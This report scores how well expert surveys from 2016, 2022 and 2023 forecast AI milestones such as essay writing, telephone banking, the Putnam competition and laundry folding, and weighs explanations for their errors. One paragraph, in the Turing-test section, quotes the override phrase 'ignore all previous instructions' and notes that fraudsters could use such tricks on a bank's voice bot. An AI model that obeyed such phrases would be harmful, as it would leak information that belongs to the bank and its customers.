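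In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that service quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always speak to a human. But the assistant still handled most of the work, and by late 2025 Klarna said it was doing the equivalent of 853 full-time employees' work.

The surveys covered only whether a machine could do the job, so firms' use of bots is a poor guide to whether this milestone has been met. A firm may use a bot that is worse than its staff because the bot is cheap, as Siemiatkowski's admission suggests. A firm may also keep its staff even though a machine could do the job, because of regulators, unions or customers who want to talk to a person.

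As of December 2026, the milestone is unresolved, though a leading lab could probably meet it within a year if it worked closely with a bank. Speech is no longer much of an obstacle, and by 2025 the best models could complete most multi-step service tasks, at least when customers typed. The main doubt is whether a 95% success rate would be good enough for unusual requests and attempted fraud. A bank could settle this by randomly assigning callers to a machine or a human and publishing how many problems each solved, how many serious mistakes each made and how annoyed the callers were.

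### Why passing a Turing test doesn't settle it

Language models have passed a Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026; results first released in 2025) had judges hold two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decide which was the person. The 284 participants were psychology students and paid online workers, and each game lasted five minutes. If judges can't distinguish the machine from a person, they should choose it as the person half of the time.

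| System | Judged to be the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

Longer conversations didn't change the result much. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and a 15-minute limit. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

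A bank operator needs different skills from those tested in these games. The conversations were typed, and the machines only had to talk, not carry out tasks such as cancelling a stolen card. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games, for example about the other person's job or daily life, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Some of the traits that helped the machines win would make them worse at helping bank customers. They played an introverted young person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture. Judges often took a gap in knowledge as a sign of a real person, and they were usually right, so a machine did better if it seemed not to know things. A customer who needs help with a bank's website wants a machine that knows the answer. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather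 than intelligence.

Failing the Turing test is just as uninformative. GPT-4o scored slightly below ELIZA, a program that follows simple rules and has no knowledge of banking or anything else, even though GPT-4o would be far more useful on a bank's phone line.

The judges who used tricks such as telling the other party to "ignore all previous instructions" were among the best at spotting the machine. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the tricks themselves worked or whether skilled judges happened to use them. This matters for banks because a fraudster could try the same tricks on a bank's voice bot, which might then reveal something more valuable than the fact that it is a machine.

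### Dates for the six milestones

As with the translation milestones, the earliest dates allow for the year of leeway in the surveys' test. "Not yet shown" is the judgment under a strict reading, which requires a direct comparison with the people named in the milestone's wording.

| Milestone | Earliest defensible date | Best-supported date | Latest defensible date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factoid questions | February 2022 | September 2025 (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) | Not yet shown |
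| Open-ended factual questions | December 2020 | February 2023 (Bing's chatbot) | Not yet shown |
| Questions with no definite answer | November 2021 | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | March 2023 (GPT-4) |
| Telephone banking | August 2024 | Unresolved, but probably feasible by late 2026 | Not yet shown |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | September 2021 | September 2022 (Whisper) | 2024 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | May 2021 | Unresolved, but probably 2022 for single sentences | Not yet shown |

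The earliest date for open-ended questions is a year before WebGPT and rests on the generous assumption that OpenAI's contractors were experts. The earliest date for factoids is counted back from Bing's chatbot and assumes that a tie with an expert on ordinary questions is enough. The earliest date for phone banking is based on GPT-5's results with simulated customers.

The year's leeway doesn't apply to the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", so a system that a lab could have built but didn't would not count. Their list left out the three question-answering milestones but kept phone banking, transcription and reading aloud. By their wording, transcription was achieved no earlier than Whisper's release, and phone banking remains unmet until someone demonstrates it.

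## Scoring the forecasts: how early or late the milestones came

Six of the eleven language and speech milestones have reasonably firm dates. Five of the six came between a few months and nearly four years earlier than the 2016 panel expected, and all six came earlier than the 2022 panel expected. The biggest errors were outside language. The 2016 panel expected AI to take more than twenty years longer than it did to match the best students in a mathematics competition, and expected it to fold laundry and master Angry Birds years too soon.

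### Levermore's score for the 2016 panel

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 of the 2016 milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The survey's test allowed a year's leeway, so he treated anything that AI had publicly done by then as feasible a year earlier. He compared his grades with what the panel had expected to be feasible within 5.5 years.

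He judged that AI had met 10 of the milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The 10 included the three question-answering milestones but not the history essay. The panel's median answers implied about 9. He got that number by estimating the chance the panel gave each milestone, from 5% for the four least likely to 90% for winning the World Series of Poker, and adding up the chances.

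Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened. If *p* is the probability for a milestone and *o* is 1 when AI met it and 0 when it didn't, the score for *N* milestones is

B = (1/N) · Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

The median answers give years only for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, so Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last of these that the panel had reached by 5.5 years. He rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. For example, the panel gave the essay a 10% chance within 2 years and a 50% chance within 7, so it counted as 10%. His rulings then give these penalties:

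| Probability after rounding | Met | Unmet | Penalty if met | Penalty if unmet | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.2125, which Levermore reported as 0.21. About 70% of the total comes from six milestones that AI met after the panel had given them a 10% chance. Three of these were language or speech tasks: transcription, open-ended factual questions and questions with no definite answer. The others were writing simple Python code, explaining moves in a computer game and generating video of a scene from a new angle.

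Levermore worried that his rounding was unfair to the experts, but it made little difference. Drawing straight lines between each milestone's three median answers and reading off the chance at 5.5 years instead gives a score of 0.216. The panel's score improves on the milestones that AI met but worsens about as much on those it didn't, especially Angry Birds, where the forecast chance rises from 50% to 80%.

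He also tested whether the panel would have done better by expecting everything earlier or later. Making every forecast 1.5 times earlier raised the score to 0.29, and making every one 1.5 times later raised it to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both). If his stated rounding rule also applies to the shifted forecasts, the differences shrink, with scores of 0.25 for the earlier dates and 0.24 for the later ones. The actual forecasts still score best, so the panel had the overall pace about right.

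It is less clear that the panel knew which milestones would come first. Levermore reassigned the forecasts to the milestones at random and got a much worse score, 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew where progress would be fastest. But he did this only once, and the average over all possible reassignments is 0.27. Someone who expected nine milestones and gave all 32 the same 28% chance would have scored 0.216, almost as well as the panel. The experts did know something about the order, but misplaced confidence worsened their score by about as much as that knowledge improved it.

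### Objections to Levermore's rulings

Levermore's first version had a score of 0.19. He changed two rulings after readers objected, deciding that AI could explain its moves in games but couldn't yet beat the best StarCraft players. DeepMind's AlphaStar had ranked above 99.8% of players but did not reliably beat the champions. Another reader replied that DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and that a version without this limit might have beaten anyone.

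The StarCraft ruling had no effect on the score because the panel gave that milestone a 50% chance, which carries a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met. The whole rise from 0.19 to 0.21 came from the ruling on explaining moves, which the panel put at 10%. Each ruling on a milestone at 10% moves the overall score by 0.025, so a few debatable ones can change it considerably. If all the doubtful rulings concern such milestones, Levermore's own range of 7 to 15 met milestones corresponds to scores from 0.14 to 0.34.

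The Python ruling is one of these. Under the milestone, the system is "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that language models had trained on public code, including sorting programs. Levermore answered that "given" refers to the task instructions, not the training. His reading is plausible, but the opposite one would lower the panel's score to 0.19.

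Stein-Perlman also objected to counting language models for the milestone on sorting long lists, which requires a system to learn to sort lists much longer than any it trained on. Levermore's evidence was a different kind of program, which used machine learning to sort up to a billion numbers more than three times as fast as a standard method. Stein-Perlman eventually deferred to him. The milestone isn't really about speed, but the panel's forecast was 50% here too, so the ruling doesn't affect the score.

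Several readers thought Levermore was wrong about the essay. One pointed to a philosophy professor who had called a paper the best in the class before the student admitted using ChatGPT. Levermore replied that the student might have written part of it. A history teacher then marked a ChatGPT essay on the milestone's own question about whaling and gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. After GPT-4 came out, Levermore said he thought it met the milestone, but he left the published ruling unchanged.

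### Alexander's comparison of the two panels

The writer Scott Alexander also graded the forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in 2023. He used the median answers from both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and three judges helped decide what AI had achieved.

Alexander found no consistent bias in the 2016 panel. By his count, the experts' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and the essay-writing milestone came in 2023, as forecast. Only Angry Birds fell outside the panel's 10% and 90% dates. His table seems to contain seven or eight milestones that the panel expected too early, depending on whether a half-year difference counts, but this is still close to an even split.

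He judged the 2022 panel far more harshly. Nine milestones had come earlier than the panel expected and none later. Eight of the nine had come before the date by which the panel gave them a 10% chance of happening.

The count of nine early milestones and no late ones is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest forecast in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so any milestone AI had met when Alexander was writing in 2023 had to be early, and none could yet be late. The eight surprises are much stronger evidence, because if the panel's 10% dates had been reliable, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have been met before those dates.

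Alexander dates three of the nine milestones to before the survey began: poker to 2019, and sorting images into new classes and writing simple Python code to 2021. The panel expected poker to take five more years and each of the others to take three. Some respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would cover only things AI couldn't yet do.

Alexander answers this objection with five milestones that his judges said ChatGPT met within four months of the survey's close. The panel had forecast that these would take five, four, five, ten and nine years. Based on his table, the milestones appear to be sorting long lists, the three question-answering milestones and explaining moves in a game.

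Three of those rulings are doubtful. The factoid and open-ended milestones require web search, which ChatGPT lacked at first, and Stein-Perlman's objection applies to the sorting ruling. Excluding these three still leaves the largest errors, which were on the other two milestones. The panel expected good answers to questions with no definite answer to take ten years, and explanations of game moves to take nine.

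Alexander counts two milestones, transcription and video from a new angle, as met when he grades the 2016 panel but as unmet when he grades the 2022 panel. Counting them as met for both would give the 2022 panel eleven milestones that came early instead of nine.

The 2022 panel was also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the panel expected AI to master a task and whether it had done so. The panel expected Angry Birds soonest, and AI still hadn't mastered it.

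### How much depends on the essay ruling

Alexander called the 2016 forecast for the essay exactly right, but other reasonable choices of dates make it about four years too late. The forecast date is mid-2023 by the panel's median answer and early 2026 by its aggregate, and there are three defensible dates for when machines could write the essay.

| When the essay became feasible | Error against the median answer | Error against the aggregate date |
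| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021, a year before ChatGPT | 1.6 years early | 4.2 years early |
| November 2022, with davinci-003 and ChatGPT | 0.6 years early | 3.2 years early |
| March 2023, with GPT-4 | 0.3 years early | 2.9 years early |

Machines reached the essay milestone earlier than forecast in every case. The choice of statistic changes the error by 2.6 years and the choice of date changes it by 1.3 years, so using the median answer reduces the error more than using a stricter marker for the milestone.

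The essay's effect on the Brier score depends just as much on the method. Levermore's rounding gives the essay a 10% chance, so ruling it met raises its penalty from 0.01 to 0.81 and the overall score from 0.21 to 0.24. A gamma curve through the same three median answers gives it about a 40% chance after 5.5 years. Ruling it met then raises its penalty from 0.16 to 0.36 and the overall score by less than 0.01.

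### The language milestones up to December 2026

The table below makes the same comparison for all eleven language and speech milestones. The 2016 columns give the median answer first and then the aggregate. The 2022 forecasts are the median answers from Alexander's table. The errors are based on the time from the middle of each survey year to the best-supported date. Brackets show the earliest and latest defensible dates.

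| Milestone | When feasible | 2016 forecast (years) | 2016 error (years) | 2022 forecast (years) | 2022 error (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-school history essay | November 2022 (November 2021 to March 2023) | 7 / 9.6 | 0.6 early / 3.2 early | 3 | 2.6 early |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | March 2023 (March 2022 to April 2025) | 7 / 8.0 | 0.3 early / 1.3 early | 5 | 4.3 early |
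| Factoid questions | September 2025 (February 2022 to not yet shown) | 5 / 7.2 | 4.2 late / 2.0 late | 4.5 | 1.3 early |
| Open-ended factual questions | February 2023 (December 2020 to not yet shown) | 10 / 9.8 | 3.4 early / 3.2 early | 5 | 4.4 early |
| Questions with no definite answer | November 2022 (November 2021 to March 2023) | 10 / 10.0 | 3.6 early / 3.6 early | 10 | 9.6 early |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | September 2022 (September 2021 to 2024) | 10 / 7.8 | 3.8 early / 1.6 early | 5 | 4.8 early |
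| Telephone banking | Unresolved (August 2024 to not yet shown) | 6 / 8.2 | At least 2.1 late / unclear | 5 | Not yet due |
| Translate speech, learning from subtitled films | Unresolved (May 2021 to still unmet) | 10 / 10.0 | Unclear | 6 | Not yet due |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | Unresolved (May 2021 to not yet shown) | 10 / 9.0 | Unclear | 5 | Not yet due |
| Translate a new language from one document | Unresolved (February 2023 to still unmet) | 20 / 16.6 | Not yet due | 10 | Not yet due |
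| *New York Times* bestseller | Unresolved (early 2025 to still unmet) | 30 / 33.0 | Not yet due | 10 | Not yet due |

The six milestones with a best-supported date came an average of 1.3 years earlier than the 2016 median answers and 1.8 years earlier than the 2016 aggregate dates. They came an average of 4.5 years earlier than the 2022 median answers. The 2022 panel's average error was more than twice as large even though it answered six years later, when GPT-3 was already available.

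These averages exaggerate how early the language milestones came, because they include only milestones that AI has met. They leave out telephone banking, which is late by the 2016 median answer on any defensible date, because it has no best-supported date. The problem is worse for the 2022 panel. Less than four and a half years had passed by December 2026, so any task the panel put five or more years away must have come early if AI has met it. Even so, if the panel was right to expect such tasks to take five years, AI should not have met several of them within nine months.

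The small errors in the 2016 column are also weak evidence of skill. Zhang and colleagues give the spread of 26 answers on when the main translation milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached. A quarter of the answers were 5 years or less, a quarter were 12 years or more, and the full range was 2 to 40 years. With that much disagreement, a median that was off by four months was partly lucky. An error of three or four years is harder to attribute to chance, particularly when several milestones have errors that large in the same direction.

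### Scoring the ten-year probabilities

The ten-year mark for the 2016 survey passed in mid-2026, so the forecasts can now be tested more fairly by including the unmet milestones. The fixed-years respondents had stated a chance for exactly this date. For the fixed-probability respondents, the ten-year chance comes from their median answers, interpolated linearly between the 50% and 90% dates for the essay and the main translation milestone.

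| Form of the question | Milestones expected by mid-2026, out of 11 | Brier score if the five unresolved ones are unmet | Brier score if all five are met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-years | 4.2 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Fixed-probability | 5.8 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Going by the best-supported dates, at least six milestones had arrived. The fixed-probability respondents therefore predicted close to the right number if all the unresolved milestones are unmet, and too few otherwise. The fixed-years respondents predicted too few in either case.

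The two forms get the same score on the strict rulings for different reasons. The fixed-years group did badly on the essay, which it thought only 25% likely, and somewhat badly on questions with no definite answer. The fixed-probability group did better on both but was penalized 0.81 on telephone banking, which it thought 90% likely. If a bank showed that a machine had been able to do the job by mid-2026, the group's score would fall from 0.21 to 0.14, a larger improvement than any other unresolved milestone could bring.

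### Mathematics

Language might seem unusually surprising only because people chose to check it, but mathematics was more surprising. Grace and colleagues report that the aggregate forecast in the 2016 survey was 33.8 years, or 2050, for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The forecast was 43.4 years, or 2059, for AI to routinely come up with and prove theorems that top journals would publish.

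AI reached the Putnam standard by the end of 2025, about 24 years earlier than the 2016 aggregate forecast. That November, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The model could have seen those problems in training, but the 2025 exam was new when Axiom, an American start-up, produced computer-checked proofs for all twelve of its problems in December, although some took longer than the six hours that students get.

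The 2022 panel did much better on the Putnam. Its median forecast was five years, or mid-2027, according to Alexander's table, which was off by less than two years. This is an exception to the panel's poor record, and it is hard to explain if the respondents were ignoring recent progress.

Whether AI has reached the theorem milestone depends on how one reads "including generating the theorems to prove". Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. This is strong evidence that AI can prove publishable theorems on its own. But people had chosen the problems, and a strict reader could say the milestone still requires a system that routinely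 finds its own.

If the milestone was reached in October 2026, the 2016 aggregate forecast was 33 years too late, and the 2022 median forecast of 15 years was nearly 11 years too late. The 2023 panel had seen GPT-4 and still gave an aggregate forecast of 22 years, about 19 years too late.

The 2023 survey added the harder task of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with no further human input. Grace and colleagues report an aggregate forecast of 27 years, the longest for any of the 39 tasks. But OpenAI's October results came largely from single prompts, so the requirement of no further human input no longer looks like a serious obstacle.

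Other forecasters have made the same kind of error on tests with clear scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites a September 2025 paper in which both AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). These tests don't require anyone to decide what counts as "good", so disputes over such decisions can't explain all of the error on language and mathematics.

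### Games and robots

The 2016 panel's forecasts for several physical tasks and games were too early, as Levermore noted in 2023. Most of those forecasts look worse now because the tasks are still undone, but the running race is an exception.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast (years) | 2016 error (years) | 2022 forecast (years) | 2022 error (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 / 3.0 | At least 6.4 late / 7.4 late | 2 | At least 2.4 late |
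| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 / 5.6 | At least 4.9 late / 4.8 late | 5 | Not yet due |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 / 8.4 | At least 0.4 late / 2.0 late | 5 | Not yet due |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 10 / 11.8 | 0.2 early / 2.0 early | 10 | 6.2 early |

The "at least" figures run to December 2026 and assume that a task is not yet feasible if nobody has demonstrated it. That assumption is weakest for Angry Birds. Researchers have for years held a competition for programs that play the game, and no program appears to have beaten the best human players at new levels. But well-funded labs have had little reason to try, and one of them could quite possibly build a winning system within a year. If so, the milestone is already feasible, and nobody knows how late it came.

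The laundry forecast is a clearer failure, because robotics companies have been working hard on the task. In 2024, the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them. But it was much slower than a person, and the milestone requires folding "as well and as fast" as the median clothing store employee. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a robot matched both the speed and the quality.

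To build a LEGO set, a robot must read instructions, find small parts and press them together accurately, sometimes for thousands of steps. In 2025, the company Generalist showed robots copying structures that a person had just built from a few bricks. That is impressive for general-purpose arms, but far short of building any set on sale.

The race looked just as far off until recently. In April 2025, the winner of a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing took two hours and 40 minutes, far slower than a good amateur. In the 2026 race, a robot from the Chinese phone company Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, compared with the men's road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. The robot didn't race the best human runners directly, so a strict judge might wait for a head-to-head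 result. On speed alone, the 2016 median forecast of ten years was almost exactly right, and the 2022 panel's forecast, also ten years, was about six years too late.

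## Testing explanations for the errors

The 2022 panel did worse than the 2016 panel because it gave later dates, even though it had seen the field advance quickly since the first survey. The median answers for the six language and speech milestones with firm dates moved just over three years later on average, which accounts for the whole difference between the panels. Few individuals had changed their minds, because the 2022 panel was mostly new. Only about 45 of its respondents had also taken part in 2016, according to Alexander.

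### Forecasts that stay the same distance away

Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the observation that people always seem to expect human-level AI in about thirty years. Alexander suggests that something similar happened with the milestones. Respondents who think a task is hard but possible may give whatever number of years sounds reasonable, and the same number sounds reasonable in any year. For a milestone reached in late 2022, "six years" was an excellent forecast in 2016 but a bad one in 2022. On this view, the 2016 panel was accurate by luck, and later panels used the same method and were less accurate.

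Alexander found that the predicted dates for the 32 milestones moved later by a median of three years between the surveys. That is halfway between the six years expected if people always predicted that a milestone was the same number of years away and the zero expected if they kept to the same calendar dates.

That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a consistent forecaster also has to give a later date when time passes and a task is still undone. Take someone who in 2016 held a gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 4 years, which roughly fits the panel's median answers for the essay. The chance of still waiting after *t* years is

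S(t) = (1 + t/4) · e^(−t/4)

This person initially expects even odds after 6.7 years. S(6) is 56%, so if six years pass without a machine-written essay, the new halfway point comes when S(t) falls to 28%, 10.2 years after the survey. The forecast has then slipped by 3.5 years without any inconsistency, while the panel's answer for the essay slipped by only two years.

Repeating this calculation for all six dated milestones, with curves of the same shape, gives an average slip of 3.2 years, almost exactly the slip observed. Narrower curves would give a smaller slip. With shape 4, a ten-year forecast slips by 1.2 years instead of 2.8. The 2022 answers therefore look like the 2016 forecasts updated only for the fact that AI hadn't done these tasks yet. That is a serious failure in researchers who had seen GPT-3, but Platt's law isn't needed to explain the slip.

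The law does better for tasks that had seemed close in 2016. Sorting the dates in Alexander's tables by the length of the 2016 forecast gives this pattern:

| 2016 median answer | Milestones | Median change in the date by 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10 years | 13 | 5 years later |
| Exactly 10 years | 15 | 1 year later |
| Over 10 years | 4 | 19 years earlier |

Among the 13 nearest tasks, the typical forecast date moved five years later over a six-year period, close to what Platt's law predicts. Some of this shift is probably due to chance, because each milestone received few answers in 2016 and the shortest forecasts were partly short by accident. A new sample would tend to give longer ones.

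The other rows fit the law badly. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median answers were exactly ten years, and in 2022, 16 of the 32 were exactly five years. Respondents seem to have favored a round number in each survey, but the number halved, so they presumably noticed some progress. The HLMI forecast doesn't fit either, because its date moved by only one year between the surveys, so the wait became shorter.

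The popularity of "five years" as a forecast also helps explain why the correlation between the expected and actual order of arrival was so low. Half of the milestones were tied, so the panel had hardly ranked them.

### Not knowing what AI could already do

If respondents didn't know what existing systems could do, they would give future dates for tasks AI had already done, as they did for poker, simple Python code and sorting images. Poker is the most striking case because the result had been in the news. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at Texas hold 'em, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three of Alexander's judges agreed this met the milestone. Three years later, the panel's median forecast still put the milestone five years away.

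This explanation also accounts for the contrast between the panels. In 2016 AI had done few if any of the tasks on the list, so being out of date had little effect on a respondent's forecasts. By 2022 AI had done several and was close to doing more, so being two or three years behind the research was enough to make a forecast badly wrong.

Experts could be this far behind because machine learning is a large field, and someone who works on robot arms has no particular reason to follow progress in poker AI. The questionnaire didn't encourage research either. Grace and colleagues estimate that the 2023 version took a median of 16 minutes, and it covered extinction risk and the automation of work as well as the milestones. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

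The publicity around ChatGPT allows a partial test of whether ignorance caused the errors. If it did, ChatGPT should have corrected forecasts for tasks that people could now watch it do, but should not have affected the poker forecast. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average predicted wait for simple Python code fell by 2.5 years. The wait fell by 1.0 years for poker and 0.2 years for sorting images, neither more than the time between the surveys. These differences are in the expected direction, but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could have produced them.

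### Suspicion of the question

A respondent who knew about Pluribus might still have hesitated to answer "zero" in a survey about the future, and could have found reasons in the question's wording. The question was about the World Series of Poker, a tournament in which players' stacks grow and shrink, but Pluribus played with everyone's chips reset after each hand.

Alexander's control group is the five milestones that his judges credited to ChatGPT. Nobody had demonstrated those tasks when the survey closed, so respondents had no reason to suspect a trick. If suspicion had caused the errors, the forecasts for these five should have been much better than those for the three solved tasks, but they were worse, with median answers averaging 6.7 years against 3.7. Leaving out the doubtful ChatGPT rulings would widen the gap. So suspicion may have added a few years to the poker forecast, but it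 can't explain the errors on language.

Respondents may instead have read the milestones more strictly than the people who later graded them. The organisers used the same wording in 2016 and 2022, so this explains the difference between the panels only if respondents' standards rose in between. That is plausible, because an essay that stayed on topic for a page would have been astonishing before GPT-3. A researcher who had since seen GPT-3 invent facts might have imagined a much stricter teacher grading the essay.

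The largest error, on questions with no definite answer, counts against this explanation because that milestone was the most leniently worded of the three on question answering. A stricter reading should have had the most effect on the milestones that require beating an expert, but the panel expected those to take about half as long.

### Doubts about scaling

GPT-3 used much the same design as GPT-2 but was over a hundred times larger. People who expected scaling to keep working could have predicted that a larger model would soon write good essays. Most of the survey's respondents worked in other areas, such as vision or learning theory, and may not have expected scaling to improve language models so much.

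If the forecasts were wrong because outsiders misjudged language research, language researchers should have been more optimistic. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed them for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) in May and June 2022, just as the AI Impacts survey was starting. The 327 respondents had each co-authored at least two papers at the main computational linguistics venues in the previous three years.

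Doubts about scaling were also common among the specialists. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with any resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. They had expected 47% of their colleagues to agree, and this gap between predicted and actual opinion was the largest in the survey. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, would be necessary for some important problems, and over 72% thought the field focused too much on scale.

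The survey by Michael and colleagues shows that specialists shared the doubts, but not that their forecasts would have been as late, because it didn't ask for dates. Its question about scaling was also extreme, so someone could deny that scaling would solve every important problem by 2100 and still expect a good school essay by 2023. In addition, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The sample covered about 5% of the people eligible, and 73% of respondents worked in academia, while companies had trained the largest models.

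A better test would compare language researchers' forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys with those of other respondents. The questionnaire included a question about which area of AI people had worked in longest, but no such comparison has appeared. Grace and colleagues did compare respondents by publication venue. In 2023, respondents from NeurIPS and ICML differed from those at the four added venues by at most 0.6 years on every language and speech milestone except phone banking, where the gap was 1.3 years. None of the six venues specializes in language, so this is little evidence about specialists, but it does suggest that the choice of conferences didn't cause the errors.

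Other people reacted to scaling before ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a forecasting competition website, the expected date of a fairly modest general AI became much earlier around April 2022. Alexander reports that most commenters attributed this to PaLM, a Google language model that used more computing power than GPT-3 and improved about as much as earlier trends implied. The evidence was therefore public two months before the AI Impacts survey opened.

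### Small samples and the form of the question

Small samples can't explain why the 2022 panel did worse than the 2016 panel. Random error should make forecasts too early as often as too late, and it should shrink as more people answer. The 2022 survey had roughly twice as many answers per milestone, yet its errors were larger and nearly all in one direction. Chance better explains why the 2016 panel came so close on the essay and translation milestones.

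The form of the question doesn't help explain the errors either. The comparison uses the fixed-probability form for both panels, and that form tends to produce earlier dates. Including the fixed-years answers would probably have made the 2022 panel look worse.

People with a settled view about when a machine will write an essay shouldn't change it by years depending on how someone asks. The gap between the two forms of the question therefore suggests that many respondents made up an answer on the spot. Such answers are easily influenced by round numbers and by whatever the respondent has read recently.

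### What changed after ChatGPT

The 2023 survey repeated all 32 milestones fourteen months after the 2022 survey, so it is a good test of what respondents learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues report that the aggregate dates moved earlier for 21 milestones and later for 11. On average they moved 1.0 years earlier, a modest revision given how much language models had improved between the surveys.

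In the fixed-probability answers, the predicted wait fell by an average of 2.7 years for the eleven language and speech milestones and 1.1 years for the other 21. Because about 1.1 years passed between the surveys, the predicted dates moved about a year and a half earlier for language and speech and hardly moved for the rest.

If Platt's law had held, the waits wouldn't have shrunk. The pattern fits much better with people not having known how good language models were and then finding out. The waits fell most for writing a bestseller and for answering questions with no definite answer. AI Impacts puts the new aggregate date for the bestseller at about 2030, less than half as far away as it was in 2022.

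The respondents don't seem to have applied the lesson to mathematics, where the next big surprise came. The wait they predicted for publishable theorems didn't fall, although a fall of seven years is just within the margin of error.

Experts in 2023 still gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of 18 tasks, but some of these delays were correct. The dates forecast in 2016 for laundry and Angry Birds had already passed without machines achieving either, so anyone answering in 2023 had to give later ones.

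The error on the essay milestone is harder to excuse, because the predicted calendar date barely moved after ChatGPT came out. Nearly every respondent must have known by October 2023 that GPT-4 could write essays, so ignorance of the technology is no longer a believable explanation. It is more likely that respondents read the milestone strictly. They may have counted invented facts as failures, or assumed that the essay had to get past detectors that look for AI text as well as copying. Some may have been reluctant to write "zero" in a survey about the future.

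Ignorance of recent progress is the best single explanation for the 2022 errors on language, and a strict reading of the survey questions probably explains much of the error that remained in 2023. Doubts about scaling may have made the ignorance worse, since a researcher who expects large language models to stall soon has little reason to follow their progress.

### Whether other forecasters did better

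The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began commissioning forecasts of benchmark scores in August 2021 through Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests. The forecasters expected the best score in mid-2022 on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%.

Some forecasters did better in the second year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best MATH score by the end of June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, so he had expected slightly too much. He slightly underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where the result was at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well as he did. The Hypermind forecasters were badly wrong about MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two methods that existed at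 the time would already have given 74.2%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a much more thorough exercise. From the summer of 2022 until the end of October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and competed for rewards. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

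| Outcome | Experts in AI | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The 16-minute questionnaire can't be the only reason for the AI Impacts panel's errors, because the tournament's forecasters had months to think and still underestimated progress. The AI experts in the tournament did better than the superforecasters, but there were few of them. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* shows that between five and nine answered the questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

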